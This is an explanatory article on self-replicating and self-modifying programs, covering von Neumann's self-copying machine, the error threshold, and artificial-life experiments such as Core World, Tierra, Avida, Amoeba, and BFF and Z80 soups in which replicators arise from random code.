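# Self-replicating and self-modifying programs: what they learn when left unsupervised and connected to outside data

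## What are self-replicating and self-modifying programs, and when do they evolve?

A self-replicating program makes copies of itself or causes other machinery to make them. A self-modifying program changes its own code or the stored data that governs its behaviour. A program can have either ability without the other. For instance, a computer worm spreads copies of itself across a network but usually doesn't change its own code. If copying sometimes introduces mistakes, and some of those mistakes affect how many further copies appear, the population of copies can evolve in the same sense that bacteria do.

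The idea of a self-replicating program is nearly as old as the electronic computer. According to *From Idea to Reality* (Taylor and Dorin, 2020), the mathematician John von Neumann had worked out the logic of a self-copying machine by 1948, and in 1953 Nils Aall Barricelli, a visitor to his group in Princeton, became the first person to run evolution experiments on a computer. Since the early 1990s, researchers have studied digital organisms, which are self-copying programs that mutate and compete for processor time and memory in simulated computers. Newer experiments use language-model agents, in which a large language model (a neural network trained on huge amounts of text) chooses actions and carries them out with tools. The main question in this work is what programs acquire when no person directs them, and how this changes once they can draw on the outside world.

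### How a program can copy itself

Self-copying looks impossible at first. If a machine builds its offspring from a complete description of itself that it carries inside, the description is part of the machine, so it must also contain a description of itself, which must contain another, and so on without end.

Von Neumann avoided the regress by using one description both as instructions to follow and as data to copy. The design in *The General and Logical Theory of Automata* (1951) has three parts, which together form a machine called D. A builder, A, takes any description and assembles the machine it describes. A copier, B, duplicates the description without interpreting it, as a device might copy a punched tape. A controller, C, runs A, then B, then places the copy inside the new machine and releases it. If a description of D is inserted into D, A builds a second D, B copies the description,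 and C puts the copy into the new D. The offspring then matches the parent, including the description. The description doesn't have to describe itself because it covers only D, which was complete before the description was written.

The same trick works in plain English. Consider this instruction:

> Print the following words twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following words twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

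Following the instruction means writing the quoted words twice, first without quotation marks and then inside them, which reproduces the instruction letter for letter. The words outside the quotation marks are the instructions to follow, and the words inside are their description. The first printing turns the description into new instructions, as the builder does, and the second copies the description without interpreting it, as the copier does. Programmers call a program of this kind a quine, and every general-purpose programming language has one.

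A quine only produces text, though, and the text does nothing until something runs it. Whether a copy becomes active depends on its surroundings, and some surroundings rule out self-replication altogether. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová, 2025) proves this by constructing a cellular automaton, a row of cells that all update by the same local rule, in which one can build a computer capable of any computation but nothing can copy itself in a non-trivial way. Small processors move along the row, but a processor halts when it meets another or enters a cell that another has marked, so no processor can pass information on. "Non-trivial" excludes cases like dye spreading through a glass of water. Von Neumann similarly excluded crystal growth by requiring that a self-reproducing machine be able to undergo mutations that its offspring inherit, as quoted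 by Taylor and Dorin.

Von Neumann designed a version of his machine on a grid of cells, but no computer of his time could have run it. In 1995, Pesavento described the first implementation, a somewhat simplified one, in *von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Machine*. According to Agüera y Arcas, in *Is Life a Form of Computation?*, the machine occupies 6,329 cells, has a tape of 145,315 more, and needs 63 billion time steps to produce one offspring. Producing that offspring would take two years at a thousand steps a second.

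Digital organisms need far less machinery than von Neumann's design. An ordinary computer stores instructions in memory as numbers, so a processor can execute them and a short copying loop can duplicate them as data. The organism's genome, meaning its heritable description, is therefore its list of instructions, and the hardware already supports both of the uses that von Neumann needed.

That hardware is usually a virtual machine, which is a computer simulated in software. Virtual machines apply the same principle that von Neumann built on, Alan Turing's proof that a single "universal" machine can imitate any other machine, given a description of it. An experimenter can invent an instruction set for the virtual machine in which programs often still run after random changes. These programs are only data to the real computer, so its processor cannot directly execute whatever evolves. They run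 more slowly than ordinary programs because each simulated step takes many real ones.

### When copying becomes evolution

The most commonly cited conditions for evolution by natural selection come from the geneticist Richard Lewontin's *The Units of Selection* (1970). Individuals must differ from one another (variation), the differences must affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring must resemble their parents (heredity). These conditions don't include cells or DNA, and Lewontin stressed that any entities meeting them may evolve, whatever the mechanism of inheritance. Resources don't have to be scarce either. Two bacterial strains growing in more broth than they can use still undergo selection if one divides faster.

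The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (2007) makes two small corrections to such lists of conditions, and both matter for programs. Lewontin required fitness itself to be heritable, but it is enough for a trait linked to fitness to be heritable. If tall individuals leave more offspring and height is heritable, height will increase in the next generation even if being tall no longer leads to more offspring by then. Copies also don't have to be exact, as long as they are more like their parents than like a random member of the population.

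Counting offspring can also be misleading because it ignores how quickly they are produced. Suppose type A splits in two every day and type B every two days. Every individual of both types has two offspring, but after ten days one A has become 1,024 and one B has become 32. So a program's fitness has to mean its number of surviving copies relative to competitors over the same period, and copying faster is an advantage in itself.

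An ordinary computer worm replicates but does not evolve, because its copies rarely vary. Thomas Ray, the ecologist who built Tierra, an early world of digital organisms, wrote that worms and viruses are capable of self-replication "but fortunately, not evolution". Disks and networks check for errors as they copy, so the thousandth worm is normally identical to the first. Some copies land on better-connected machines and leave more descendants, but the descendants do not inherit this advantage because it comes from where the copy landed. The opening chapter of Taylor and Dorin's history, *Self-Reproducing Machines*, distinguishes "standard-replicators", which build faithful copies, from "evo-replicators", which also pass on variations that selection can act on.

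Occasional damage would seldom help the worm, because a random change to ordinary machine code tends to break it. Von Neumann expected mutations in his own design to be usually lethal too, but he saw that some could be harmless. If the description covers D plus an extra device F that plays no part in reproduction, an error in the F portion changes what else the machine makes but leaves its ability to copy itself intact.

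When people revise a worm and release the new versions, the resulting family of worms could evolve on Godfrey-Smith's account, even though the worm does not change on its own. Programmers would supply the mutations. Godfrey-Smith does not require variation to be random, and he treats the distinction between natural and artificial selection as unimportant to the theory.

Meeting the conditions for evolution guarantees little beyond change, as Barricelli found in his first trials, which he worked by hand on graph paper. He filled a row of squares with whole numbers. A number n copied itself n squares away, to the right if positive and to the left if negative, and a collision between two copies produced a different number. The numbers could reproduce and pass on mutations, but the row settled into a stable state, and Barricelli complained that they would never become anything more than numbers.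 He then changed the rule so that a number could reproduce only with the help of another number nearby. Groups of numbers that copied one another appeared, along with parasites and groups that repaired damage. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (Ashford, Cvjetko et al., 2026) reruns these experiments and reports that worlds with a single uniform rule produced such groups but not open-ended evolution, which keeps generating new kinds of things.

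### How copying errors limit a genome

Evolution needs some copying errors, and too many destroy whatever selection has built up. A little arithmetic shows where the limit lies.

Let u be the chance that an instruction is miscopied, and L the number of instructions in the genome. Each instruction is copied correctly with probability 1 − u, so if errors are independent, the whole genome is copied correctly with probability (1 − u)^L. Tierra's first organism had 80 instructions. With an error chance of 1 in 1,000 per instruction, its genome would be copied correctly with probability 0.999^80, or about 92 percent.

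Now suppose a fitter type makes s copies in the time that each competitor makes one. Only the fraction (1 − u)^L of those copies are perfect; the rest, in this simple model, reproduce no better than the competitors. The number of perfect copies therefore grows by a factor of s(1 − u)^L per round while the competition grows by a factor of 1. The fitter type persists only if

s(1 − u)^L > 1.

Advantage is a fixed multiplier here, and the chance of a perfect copy shrinks exponentially with length. For a type that reproduces twice as fast as its rivals (s = 2), with u still at 1 in 1,000:

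| Instructions (L) | Chance of a perfect copy | s(1 − u)^L | Does the fitter type persist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 92% | 1.85 | yes |
| 500 | 61% | 1.21 | yes |
| 692 | 50% | just above 1 | barely |
| 1,000 | 37% | 0.74 | no |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 22,000 | 0.0001 | no |

The greatest sustainable length is roughly ln(s)/u. Halving the error rate doubles this limit, while extra advantage helps much less. A type that outbreeds its rivals by only 5 percent has a limit of 48 instructions at this error rate. It cannot sustain 80, since 1.05 × 0.92 is about 0.97, which is less than 1.

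The chemist Manfred Eigen derived this limit, which biologists call the error threshold, in 1971 for the self-copying molecules that may have preceded life. It rests on the assumption that damaged copies still compete. If every error is fatal, rivals of the same length lose the same share of their offspring, so the factor (1 − u)^L cancels out of the comparison and the fitter type wins. The whole population can still die out if parents leave too few working copies to replace themselves. Instructions that can change without consequence do not count towards L, so a real genome can be longer than the formula suggests.

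Early replicating molecules needed error-correcting enzymes to maintain a long genome, but encoding those enzymes already required a long genome. Programs don't have this problem because computers copy them almost perfectly, which is why a computer worm can be many thousands of instructions long. Experimenters who want programs to evolve therefore have to add copying errors deliberately and choose the error rate.

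### Three ways a program can change

Selection is only one of the ways programs come to behave differently. Suppose a thousand copies of a program that forecasts tomorrow's temperature each use a slightly different fixed formula, and the better forecasters leave more copies. Selection across generations improves the population's forecasts on average, even though no individual program improves.

In the second, a single program compares each forecast with the next day's reading and adjusts its estimates. This is lifetime learning, a change in an individual's behaviour caused by its own experience. The program can adjust after one bad forecast, whereas selection depends on differences in reproduction that take time to add up. But what the program has learned is lost with it unless something copies its records.

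In the third, the program rewrites part of its own forecasting code, perhaps adding a step that looks up air pressure. This is self-modification, which means a program changing its own code, weights (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), memory or tools, during a run or between runs. It overlaps with lifetime learning, since a program that stores a lesson in its memory is doing both. Lifetime learning refers to what caused the change, and self-modification to how the program made it.

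The routes differ most in what happens to bad changes. Under selection, a harmful mutation tends to disappear because its carriers leave fewer copies. A program that edits itself has no such filter unless it or someone else tests the edit, and one bad edit can disable the code needed to repair it. Programs can also combine all three routes, which animals mostly cannot. A parrot does not pass a learned phrase to its chicks through its genes, but an agent that rewrites its own instructions can pass the edited version directly to its copies, so selection then acts on variation that is not purely random.

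### What "unsupervised" means, and what an open environment adds

In machine learning, "unsupervised" usually means learning from data without human labels. Here it means more broadly that either no human wrote the goal or no human checks the result. A program can meet one of these conditions without meeting the other. In experiments Barricelli ran in 1960, whenever two of his number-organisms tried to reproduce into the same place, they played a simple game called Tac Tix for it. In several runs their play improved. A human had picked the game, but no human coached the players or graded their moves. Most worlds of digital organisms have no such game, and programs just persist or disappear.

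A designer still shapes such a world by fixing the instruction set, the amount of memory and the rule for removing old programs. These choices determine which behaviours help programs survive and replicate, so a result that looks spontaneous may depend a good deal on them.

The other distinction is between closed and open environments. A closed environment receives nothing from outside after it starts, so its programs can adapt only to its rules and to one another. If its "random" mutations come from a fixed formula, as they often do in computing, a second run from the same starting state repeats the first exactly. An open environment keeps exchanging data, money or computing power with the outside world, so it can change in ways that no experimenter planned, as when prices move on a live market or someone edits a web page.

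A closed environment receives no outside data after it starts, but the programs in it can start with very different amounts of information. A digital organism may begin with 80 instructions and no information about people. A language-model agent in an equally closed simulation begins with a model trained on a large part of what people have written, so knowledge it displays later may not have come from anything that happened in the simulation. In an open environment, some programs still learn nothing. A worm with no way to store the data it encounters can spread across much of the internet without its code changing.

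## What did the first digital organisms evolve when left alone?

The programs in Thomas Ray's Tierra, a closed environment, evolved parasites, resistance to parasites and faster ways of copying themselves, and then stopped producing anything new. *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) presented the first results. A fuller version, *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, includes the code of several evolved programs.

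### Core World, where no replicator survived

Rasmussen, Feldberg and colleagues had tried something similar shortly before. *Core-Evolution* (1989) describes their simulated memory, now usually called Core World, which borrowed its instructions from Core War, a game in which players write programs that try to shut each other down. The memory was a ring of 3,584 locations, each holding one of ten kinds of instruction. Mutations occurred because the copy instruction sometimes wrote a random instruction instead of the right one. Any program could overwrite any other program within range.

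A self-copying program placed in this memory multiplied at first, but according to Ofria and Wilke in *Avida*, the copies then wrote code into one another until no working self-replicator was left. Rasmussen and colleagues report that some damaged copies turned into small loops that kept duplicating a single instruction. In one run, a comparison instruction ended up in 2,859 of the 3,584 locations. In other runs, a mixture of two instructions, MOV and SPL, took over. MOV copies an instruction to another location, and SPL starts an additional point of execution. MOV kept producing more of both and SPL kept them running, so random changes hardly disturbed the mixture.

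Rasmussen's group considered this mixture a partial success because it was a cooperative structure, but they reported that evolution got trapped there. They blamed the small number of instructions and the brittleness of the code, since almost any change to a complicated program broke it.

### What Ray changed

Ray came close to the opposite view on the number of instructions. Core War's ten instructions carry numbers, such as the address to jump to, and a mutation can alter those numbers too. Ray calculated that the set has about 10^11 members if every combination of instruction and numbers counts as a separate instruction. Tierra has 32 instructions, with no numbers attached. To produce the number 4, a program has to set a register (a small storage slot in its processor) to zero, flip the last bit to make 1, and double it twice.

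Without numbers, a program cannot jump to a numbered address either. Ray modeled his solution on molecules, which bind to one another by matching shapes. Two of the 32 instructions serve only as marks, written here as 0 and 1. A jump followed by the marks 0001 sends the processor to the nearest complementary marks, 1110, so a program can still find its parts after they have moved.

To stop programs from destroying one another, Ray gave each one sole permission to write in its own block of memory and in a second block that it could request for its offspring. Any program could still read and run the instructions in another program's block.

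The memory held about 60,000 instructions. Every program had its own virtual processor, and a circular queue gave each processor a short turn. Once the memory was about 80 percent full, a routine that Ray called the reaper began to remove programs from the top of a second queue. New programs joined at the bottom, and programs that caused errors moved up, so the reaper mostly removed old or faulty programs. The reaper left their code in memory, where other programs could run it until something overwrote it.

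Ray ran the programs on a virtual machine, partly for safety, and introduced several kinds of error. Random bits flipped anywhere in memory at a low rate. One bit also flipped for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied. Instructions occasionally gave the wrong result, so an instruction to add one sometimes added two or nothing.

### The ancestor and the mutation at instruction 42

Each run started with one program of 80 instructions, which Ray had written to debug the simulator and which could do nothing except copy itself. It works as follows:

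1. It searches backward for the marks 1111, which label its beginning, and forward for 1110, which label its end.
2. It subtracts one address from the other to get its length, 80.
3. It requests a free block of that length.
4. It jumps to its copying code, which has the label 1100. A loop there copies one instruction, reduces a counter by one, and repeats until the counter reaches zero.
5. It executes a "divide" instruction, which gives the offspring its own processor and ends the parent's permission to write there. Then it goes back to step 3.

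The parent executes 839 instructions to make its first copy and 813 for each later one, because it does not measure itself again. After about 400,000 instructions, the memory holds roughly 375 of these programs and the reaper starts running.

The label 1100 occupies positions 40 to 43, counting from zero. If a mutation flips the last bit of the instruction at position 42, the label becomes 1110, the same label that marks the program's end. A program born with this mutation searches forward for its end, stops at position 43 instead of 78, and calculates its length as 45. Its offspring gets only the first 45 instructions, which do not include the copying code.

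The 45-instruction program cannot reproduce alone, but it can near an ancestor. When it jumps to the label 1100, the search continues past the program's end into the surrounding memory, usually for 200 to 400 instructions, and finds the label in a neighbour. The short program's processor then runs the neighbour's copying code. Because the registers still hold the short program's address and length, that code copies the short program and then returns control to it.

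Ray called such programs parasites, and they typically appeared within the first few million instructions of a run. A parasite has far less to copy than its host and competes with it for memory, though it doesn't damage the host directly. Parasites also need hosts nearby. When hosts become scarce, the parasites' jumps fail, and each failure counts as an error that moves the parasite up the reaper's queue. The hosts then recover, and the two populations rise and fall in cycles like those of predators and prey.

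Parasites also affected which other programs could coexist. In one experiment, Ray switched mutation off and started with hosts of twenty different sizes. After 30 million instructions, only the eight smallest sizes remained. When he repeated the run with one type of parasite added, sixteen sizes remained, including the parasite's.

### The arms race

New types repeatedly displaced earlier ones over about a billion executed instructions. Ray checked several of these relationships by putting two types together in a fresh memory.

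Programs of 79 instructions dominated some runs for long periods, and parasites that appeared among them died out. In one test, a 45-instruction parasite placed between two 79-instruction programs reproduced a little and then disappeared, whereas the same parasite coexisted indefinitely with the original ancestor. Occasionally a 51-instruction parasite did spread among the 79-instruction programs. It descended directly from the 45-instruction parasite, with one instruction replaced by seven of unknown origin. Ray tested fourteen other types of the same length and none could spread, so the parasite's success depended on its code and not its length.

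Another program, which Ray called a hyper-parasite, used parasites' processors to copy itself. It was 80 instructions long and differed from the ancestor in 19 of them. Its copying code jumps to the hyper-parasite's own reproduction cycle instead of returning control to the program that called it, so a parasite that runs this code never gets its processor back. The hyper-parasite also measures itself again after every copy, which the ancestor does not do. When the parasite's processor reaches that step, the hyper-parasite's address and length replace the parasite's in the registers. From then on, the processor makes copies of the hyper-parasite.

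Hyper-parasites drove the parasites extinct, which left a population of closely related programs. Programs of 61 instructions then took over, and these could reproduce only next to similar programs. To return to its beginning, such a program jumps to a label at the end of a program. If a similar program lies just before it in memory, the jump lands at that neighbour's end, and execution continues into the beginning of the program that jumped. Ray described these programs as social and suggested that the arrangement persisted because it allowed shorter genomes. The programs had shortened their labels from four marks to three, which left only eight possible labels, and relying on neighbours let them use some labels twice.

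Finally, programs that Ray called cheaters evolved, with as few as 27 instructions. A cheater that happens to lie between two social programs receives the processor passing from one to the other and loads its own address and length into the registers. The social program's processor then copies the cheater.

In every case, from parasites to cheaters, one program's processor runs code in another program's memory block. The types differ in which program's address and length are in the registers when copying starts, so words like "social" and "cheater" overstate what the programs do.

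### Faster copying

Copying also became more efficient. The shortest self-copying program that evolved has 22 instructions and makes its first copy in 146 executed instructions, compared with 839 for the ancestor, a 5.75-fold improvement. Most of the gain comes from the genome being 3.6 times shorter. The remaining factor of about 1.6 comes from executing fewer instructions for each one copied. Populations could reach genome lengths of 22 to 30 instructions within 300 million executed instructions, or a few hours of computing.

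They improved fastest at about one copying error per four generations. At higher rates Ray's populations often died out.

A separate run of fifteen billion instructions produced a more intricate change. Each pass through the ancestor's copying loop copied one instruction and used further steps to test the counter and jump back. A program Ray found at the end of the run copied three instructions per pass, so it jumped back only a third as often. Programmers call this technique loop unrolling. The evolved loop executed six instructions for each one copied, compared with ten in the ancestor.

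The same program also requested 72 memory locations for its offspring, although it was only 36 instructions long. Processor time in that run was proportional to the memory a program occupied, so the larger request gave the offspring twice as much. The program doubled its measured length before requesting memory, and its loop then reduced the counter twice for every instruction copied, so copying still ended in the right place. Ray remarked that a human would be very unlikely to write code in this style.

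Loop unrolling also evolved under a different instruction set when Ray (1994) compared four sets in *Evolution, Complexity, Entropy, and Artificial Reality*. How fast and how far programs improved depended on the instruction set.

### What the programs had adapted to

Tierra's programs adapted to each other and to the rules of the virtual machine, but Ray stressed their adaptation to each other. Apart from other programs, the environment consisted of processor time and uniform memory, which would favour more efficient copying and little else. Once parasites existed, a change that stopped them from using a program's code could help that program more than a change that sped up its copying.

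But Taylor (2014) points out in *Evolution in Virtual Worlds* that the machine's rules determined which interactions could evolve. A Tierran program can search for a label in neighbouring memory and read or run what it finds there. Parasitism and everything that followed from it depended on that ability. If Ray had also prevented programs from running each other's code, the 45-instruction program would have been another broken copy. The doubled memory request also depended on a rule, because it would gain nothing in a run where every program got turns of equal length.

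So the programs adapted very closely to some details of their machine, including details whose consequences Ray had not foreseen, but they acquired no information about the world outside it.

### Why the evolution stopped

Ray initially described evolution in Tierra as open-ended, and his early long runs gave this some support. In these runs, neither short nor long programs had a built-in advantage. Programs 80-odd instructions long dominated until the system had executed between 178 million and 1.44 billion instructions. Then, within one or two million more, the populations shifted to programs 400 to 800 instructions long. Afterward, quiet periods alternated with turbulent ones.

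Ray later became much less hopeful. He wrote in *Evolution of Complexity* that, after a long productive period, Tierra "inevitably enters a period of permanent evolutionary stasis". He thought the community as a whole arguably became more complex before then, but individual programs generally did not. According to Taylor, mutations continue during stasis, but the only variations that emerge make no difference to selection.

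In *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution*, Standish found no sign that programs became more complex as genomes grew longer, which is consistent with Ray's claim about individual programs. He classed two programs as equivalent if they interacted in the same way with a standard set of other Tierran programs, then checked which positions in a genome could change without altering that behaviour. Over a run of six billion instructions, the longest genomes grew from 80 to 526 instructions. The ancestor had 62 positions where a change could affect behaviour, while a program of 397 instructions that appeared much later had only 28. Most of the added length was padding, which was no disadvantage because larger programs received more processor time in this run. Standish noted that the run was not especially long by Tierra's standards, so a slower increase in complexity remains possible.

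Stasis also occurs outside Tierra. *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics* (Bedau, Snyder and Packard, 1998) proposed a statistical test for it and applied it to Echo, another artificial world. The researchers compared how long each genotype persisted with results from a "neutral shadow", a parallel run in which births and deaths happened at the same moments but the individuals reproducing and dying were chosen at random. They counted persistence beyond the shadow's level as evidence of adaptation. Under favourable settings, adaptive novelties kept arising in Echo but the number of coexisting types stayed within bounds, whereas the number of families in the fossil record kept growing. Bedau and colleagues suspected that no existing artificial system matched the fossil record.

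The test may be too easy. In *Four Steps Toward Open-Ended Evolution*, Maley built toy models that passed it, and took their "underwhelming success" as a sign that open-ended evolution must involve more than the test measures. Even so, *Exploring Flow-Lenia Universes with a Curiosity-driven AI Scientist* (2025) and *Cultivating Machine Intelligence* (2026) both mention in passing that most artificial evolutionary systems level off.

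There are several explanations, and more than one may be true. The simplest, which Standish reports as the common view, is that the programs exhaust the possibilities of a simple environment. Consistent with this, complexity rose in Avida, a successor to Tierra, when researchers rewarded programs for arithmetic. But exhaustion cannot be the whole explanation. Some of Ray's optimisation runs stopped at 27 or 30 instructions however long he left them, even though a 22-instruction program had evolved in another run under the same settings. Those populations were stuck at a design that no small change could improve.

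Ray also noticed that optimisation undermined the interactions that had driven much of the earlier change. In runs with high mutation rates, programs became compact quickly and parasites generally died out about halfway through, but parasites persisted throughout a run with a lower rate. Once the code was compact, new ecological relationships rarely evolved, presumably because a program of 22 instructions contains little that a parasite could leave out and borrow from a neighbour.

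Taylor puts more weight on how the worlds are built. A Tierran program copies its instructions, but the system supplies each offspring with a processor and its registers. Those parts cannot evolve, so nothing comparable to the origin of multicellular life can happen unless the designer provides for it. Programs also build their offspring in free memory without taking material from anywhere, so none needs to consume another. This rules out food chains and weakens the pressure to evolve better attacks and defences. The memory is also inert, with no equivalent of gravity or light that programs could evolve to exploit. Taylor contrasts this with the virtual creatures of Karl Sims, which competed for a cube in a world with simulated physics and evolved a wide variety of bodies and tactics. Taylor compares designs rather than changing one feature of Tierra at a time, so these arguments don't establish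 how much each feature matters.

The remaining candidate is size. Tierra usually held a few hundred programs, and Taylor notes that wild species typically need around 5,000 individuals to remain viable, though he warns against applying the figure directly to software. Ray was certain that enlarging the original experiment would not be enough. He moved Tierra onto a network of computers both for the extra memory and for a varied environment, where processor time rose and fell as people used their machines.

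## Can self-copying programs arise from random code?

They can, at least in simulated computers that make copying easy. Tierra did not test this, because Ray wrote its first organism by hand. The best-known experiment that starts from random code comes from *Computational Life* (2024), a paper by Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, most of them at Google.

### The random soup

The main language in the experiments, BFF, is a variant of Brainfuck, a deliberately tiny programming language. A BFF program is a string of 64 bytes. Each byte has one of 256 values, of which ten are instructions and the rest do nothing when executed. Two markers, called heads, point to positions in the same string. The instructions move the heads, raise or lower the byte under a head by one, copy a byte from one head's position to the other's, and repeat a stretch of code. A running program can therefore overwrite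 itself.

The procedure is short:

1. Fill a "soup" with 131,072 programs made of random bytes.
2. Pick two programs at random and join them into one string of 128 bytes.
3. Run the string as a single program for a limited number of steps.
4. Cut it in the middle and return both halves to the soup, including any changes.
5. Repeat, occasionally replacing a byte at random.

Programs are copied only if the code itself does the copying, and no step measures fitness. Suppose the heads are 64 positions apart and the first program of a pair contains a loop that copies a byte and moves both heads forward. That program then writes itself over the second, leaving two copies in the soup instead of one.

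In about 40 percent of runs, replicators took over the soup within 16,000 rounds. The researchers detected this by compressing the soup's contents, since copies compress far more than random bytes. In an early run on Agüera y Arcas's laptop, described in Nautilus' *In the Beginning There Was Computation*, imperfect replicators appeared almost immediately. After about 6 million interactions, replicators abruptly began copying whole programs.

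Replicators still arose when the researchers switched off random mutation. New code could then come only from programs rewriting themselves and each other, so the researchers concluded that interaction and self-modification had produced the replicators.

In SUBLEQ, one of the languages the researchers tried, no replicators arose. SUBLEQ has a single instruction, which subtracts one number in memory from another and jumps elsewhere if the result is zero or negative. That is enough for any computation, and the researchers wrote a working SUBLEQ replicator by hand. It was much longer than the replicators in the other languages, which may explain why none arose in the runs.

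### How much the interactions contribute

Compression detects a replicator only after it has spread. *BFF* (Knierim, Versari and colleagues, 2026), from a Google group that again includes Agüera y Arcas, presents a test for individual programs. The test runs a program next to random bytes, then runs the offspring next to new random bytes, and continues for five generations on several separate strings. A program passes if at least 48 of its 64 bytes are reliably preserved.

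With this test the group could measure when the first replicator appeared, whether or not it spread. They then compared the soup with a much simpler method, which was to generate random programs and test each one:

| Source of the programs | Average number tested before the first replicator |
|---|---|
| Random bytes, all values equally likely | 29 million |
| The interacting soup | 5 million |
| Random bytes, in the proportions the soup writes shortly before a takeover | 1.7 million |
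| Random bytes, about half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with the value 64 added to the instruction group | 94,000 |

The value 64 helps because it makes it easier to set the heads exactly one program apart. With that mix, random sampling needs about 53 times fewer programs than the soup. (Knierim and colleagues give a factor of 25, but that compares programs with interactions, and each interaction produces two programs to test.)

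Interaction still helps. Sampling with no knowledge of the language is six times slower than the soup, and at that rate only about one starting soup in 220 would contain a replicator by chance. The gap is larger if random search may change only 1 byte in 100 per round, roughly as much as the soup changes, because the search then needs 440 million programs. Random search is faster than the soup only after someone adjusts the mix of bytes, although a crude adjustment is enough. With the best mix, it is faster even when it changes only 1 byte in 200.

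The reanalysis casts more doubt on a stronger claim, that digital life evolves by symbiogenesis, in which small replicators merge into progressively bigger ones, and not by random mutation and selection. Complexity Digest's *Blaise Agüera y Arcas* (2025) presented the Google experiments as showing this. Knierim's group tested whether merging was necessary. They defined a merger as the copying of neighbouring bytes that had not been copied together before, and cancelled any interaction whose mergers built on too many earlier ones. Replicators still appeared, but somewhat later. Some appeared even when the group banned copying altogether, so that programs could change only by raising or lowering single bytes. But under these restrictions the replicators did not take over the soup.

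The original observation that replicators arise and spread with no fitness function therefore still holds. Programs must interact for replicators to spread, because a program cannot replace one it never interacts with. But the group no longer believes that pairing programs is an unusually good way to discover replicators, or a good model of how organisms recombine their genes.

### Random replicators in Avida and Amoeba

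*From Entropy to Information* (Adami and LaBar, 2015) had already measured how rare replicators are in Avida, whose language has 26 instructions. It tested a billion random programs, each 15 instructions long, and found 58 replicators. Avida's designers had assumed that chance would never supply one. They based this on the standard handwritten ancestor, which is also 15 instructions long. A thousand processors, each testing a million random programs a second, would need about 50,000 years to produce that exact program.

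They explain the difference with a simple example. Imagine that a string of letters can replicate if it contains the word "origins" anywhere. A string of 1,000 letters is no less likely to qualify than a string of seven, because the other 993 letters can be anything. The probability depends on how much of the string has to be right, not on its length:

P = D^(−I)

D is the number of possible symbols, and I is the information needed to replicate, measured in symbols. Finding 58 replicators in a billion programs gives I ≈ 5.1, so replication requires only about 5 instructions' worth of information out of 15. For BFF, with 256 byte values and one replicator in 29 million, the same formula gives about 3 bytes out of 64.

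Adami and LaBar also anticipated the finding about byte mixes. When they drew instructions in the proportions found in their 58 replicators, they found 14,495 replicators among a billion programs.

In *Origin of Life in a Digital Microcosm*, C G, LaBar and colleagues (2017) tested all 209 billion programs of eight instructions, rather than a sample, and found 914 replicators, or about one in 230 million. No program of seven instructions could replicate. All 914 replicators contained the same three instructions, which request memory for an offspring, copy one instruction, and separate the offspring from the parent. These operations are built into the language, so only their arrangement has to arise by chance.

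A program that can copy itself will not necessarily evolve. In *Does self-replication imply evolvability?*, LaBar, Adami and Hintze (2015) let 170 random replicators evolve for 1,000 generations. All but about 3 percent more than doubled their fitness. In a second experiment, programs gained processor time for performing logical operations on numbers. Each of the 58 replicators of length 15 evolved at least one such operation in at least one of its ten runs. The handwritten ancestor did worst, evolving an operation in only one of its ten runs.

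Many of these random replicators also copied themselves inaccurately. Those of length 15 and 30 could not copy themselves exactly even with mutation switched off, and most produced shorter offspring. Such copying errors create variation without mutation, and a descendant may copy itself more accurately than the original program did.

The first replicator can affect what evolves later. The 914 replicators fall into two classes, with no path of single mutations between them. About three quarters return to their copying step by moving to a marked position, while the others jump by a distance held in a register. The first class grew longer genomes and evolved new logical operations, and the second rarely or never did. In *Evolvability Tradeoffs in Emergent Digital Replicators*, LaBar, Hintze and Adami (2015) had found a trade-off between two such classes when genome length was fixed, so the first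 class's advantage may depend on genomes being able to grow. When C G and colleagues put all 914 into one population, descendants of three of them won about 65 percent of 200 runs. Those three were among the fittest at the start.

Amoeba, another world modelled on Tierra, shows that chance doesn't have to produce a complete replicator. Its designers chose 32 instructions so that a random replicator would need nine essential ones. *Spontaneous Generation and Colony Formation in the Amoeba World* (2000) reports that colonies arose whose members had only seven. Execution passed between neighbouring programs, so no member needed code to keep execution within itself. *Self-Replicators Emerge from a Self-Organizing Prebiotic Computer World* (Greenbaum and Pargellis, 2017) describes a gradual build-up in a later version: some instructions became more common than others, then short pieces of code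 spread through memory, and finally some of those pieces combined into replicators. In effect, the world adjusted its own mix of instructions, as the BFF soup does before a takeover.

### The first replicator on a Z80

The Z80 is a real processor that many home computers used in the late 1970s and 1980s. The Google group simulated it running pairs of random 16-byte programs. *Life in Z80*, by Mordvintsev, Niklasson and colleagues, traced how one replicator formed.

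The process began with an instruction that writes the processor's current position to memory before jumping elsewhere. If the processor later reaches the place where that number is stored, it executes the number as an instruction. Repeated jumps filled the memory with such numbers, which eventually included the bytes 11 and D5 (in hexadecimal notation). 11 loads the next two bytes into a register, and D5 writes the register's contents to memory.

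In the repeating string 11 D5 11 D5, the load instruction reads D5 11 as data, and the write instruction then puts another D5 11 into memory. The pattern spreads until it fills both programs. The same two bytes are both executed as instructions and copied as data, which are the two ways von Neumann's self-replicating machine uses its own description.

### Replication and problem-solving together

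These replicators do nothing but copy themselves. In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) rewarded random Z80 programs for calculating polynomials. They divided 524,288 programs of 32 bytes each among 32 niches and assigned each niche a polynomial, such as 2n or n² + n. The Z80 has no multiplication instruction, so a program has to calculate n² another way, such as with a loop that adds n repeatedly.

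Before a program interacts, the system runs it on three inputs between 0 and 15. A program that gets all three right almost always interacts, while any other program interacts 30 percent of the time. In an interaction, as in BFF, the system joins two programs, runs them and splits them. Correct answers therefore give a program more opportunities to copy itself but don't copy it. In Avida, by contrast, a correct answer gives a program extra processor time for running a built-in copy instruction.

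The first replicators to spread were long chains of the load-and-write pairs just described. They filled all 32 bytes, so the number of solved tasks fell as they displaced programs that could calculate. Later, replicators built around LDIR, a Z80 instruction that copies a whole block of memory, took over. These can be as short as four bytes, which leaves 28 for arithmetic, and the number of solved tasks rose.

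LDIR replicators also survive mutation better, and they took over even when the researchers removed the tasks, though more slowly. When the researchers disabled LDIR and its closest relatives, a third design evolved that copies one byte at a time in a loop. It consistently took over when there were tasks to solve, but without them its takeover was still incomplete after ten million rounds.
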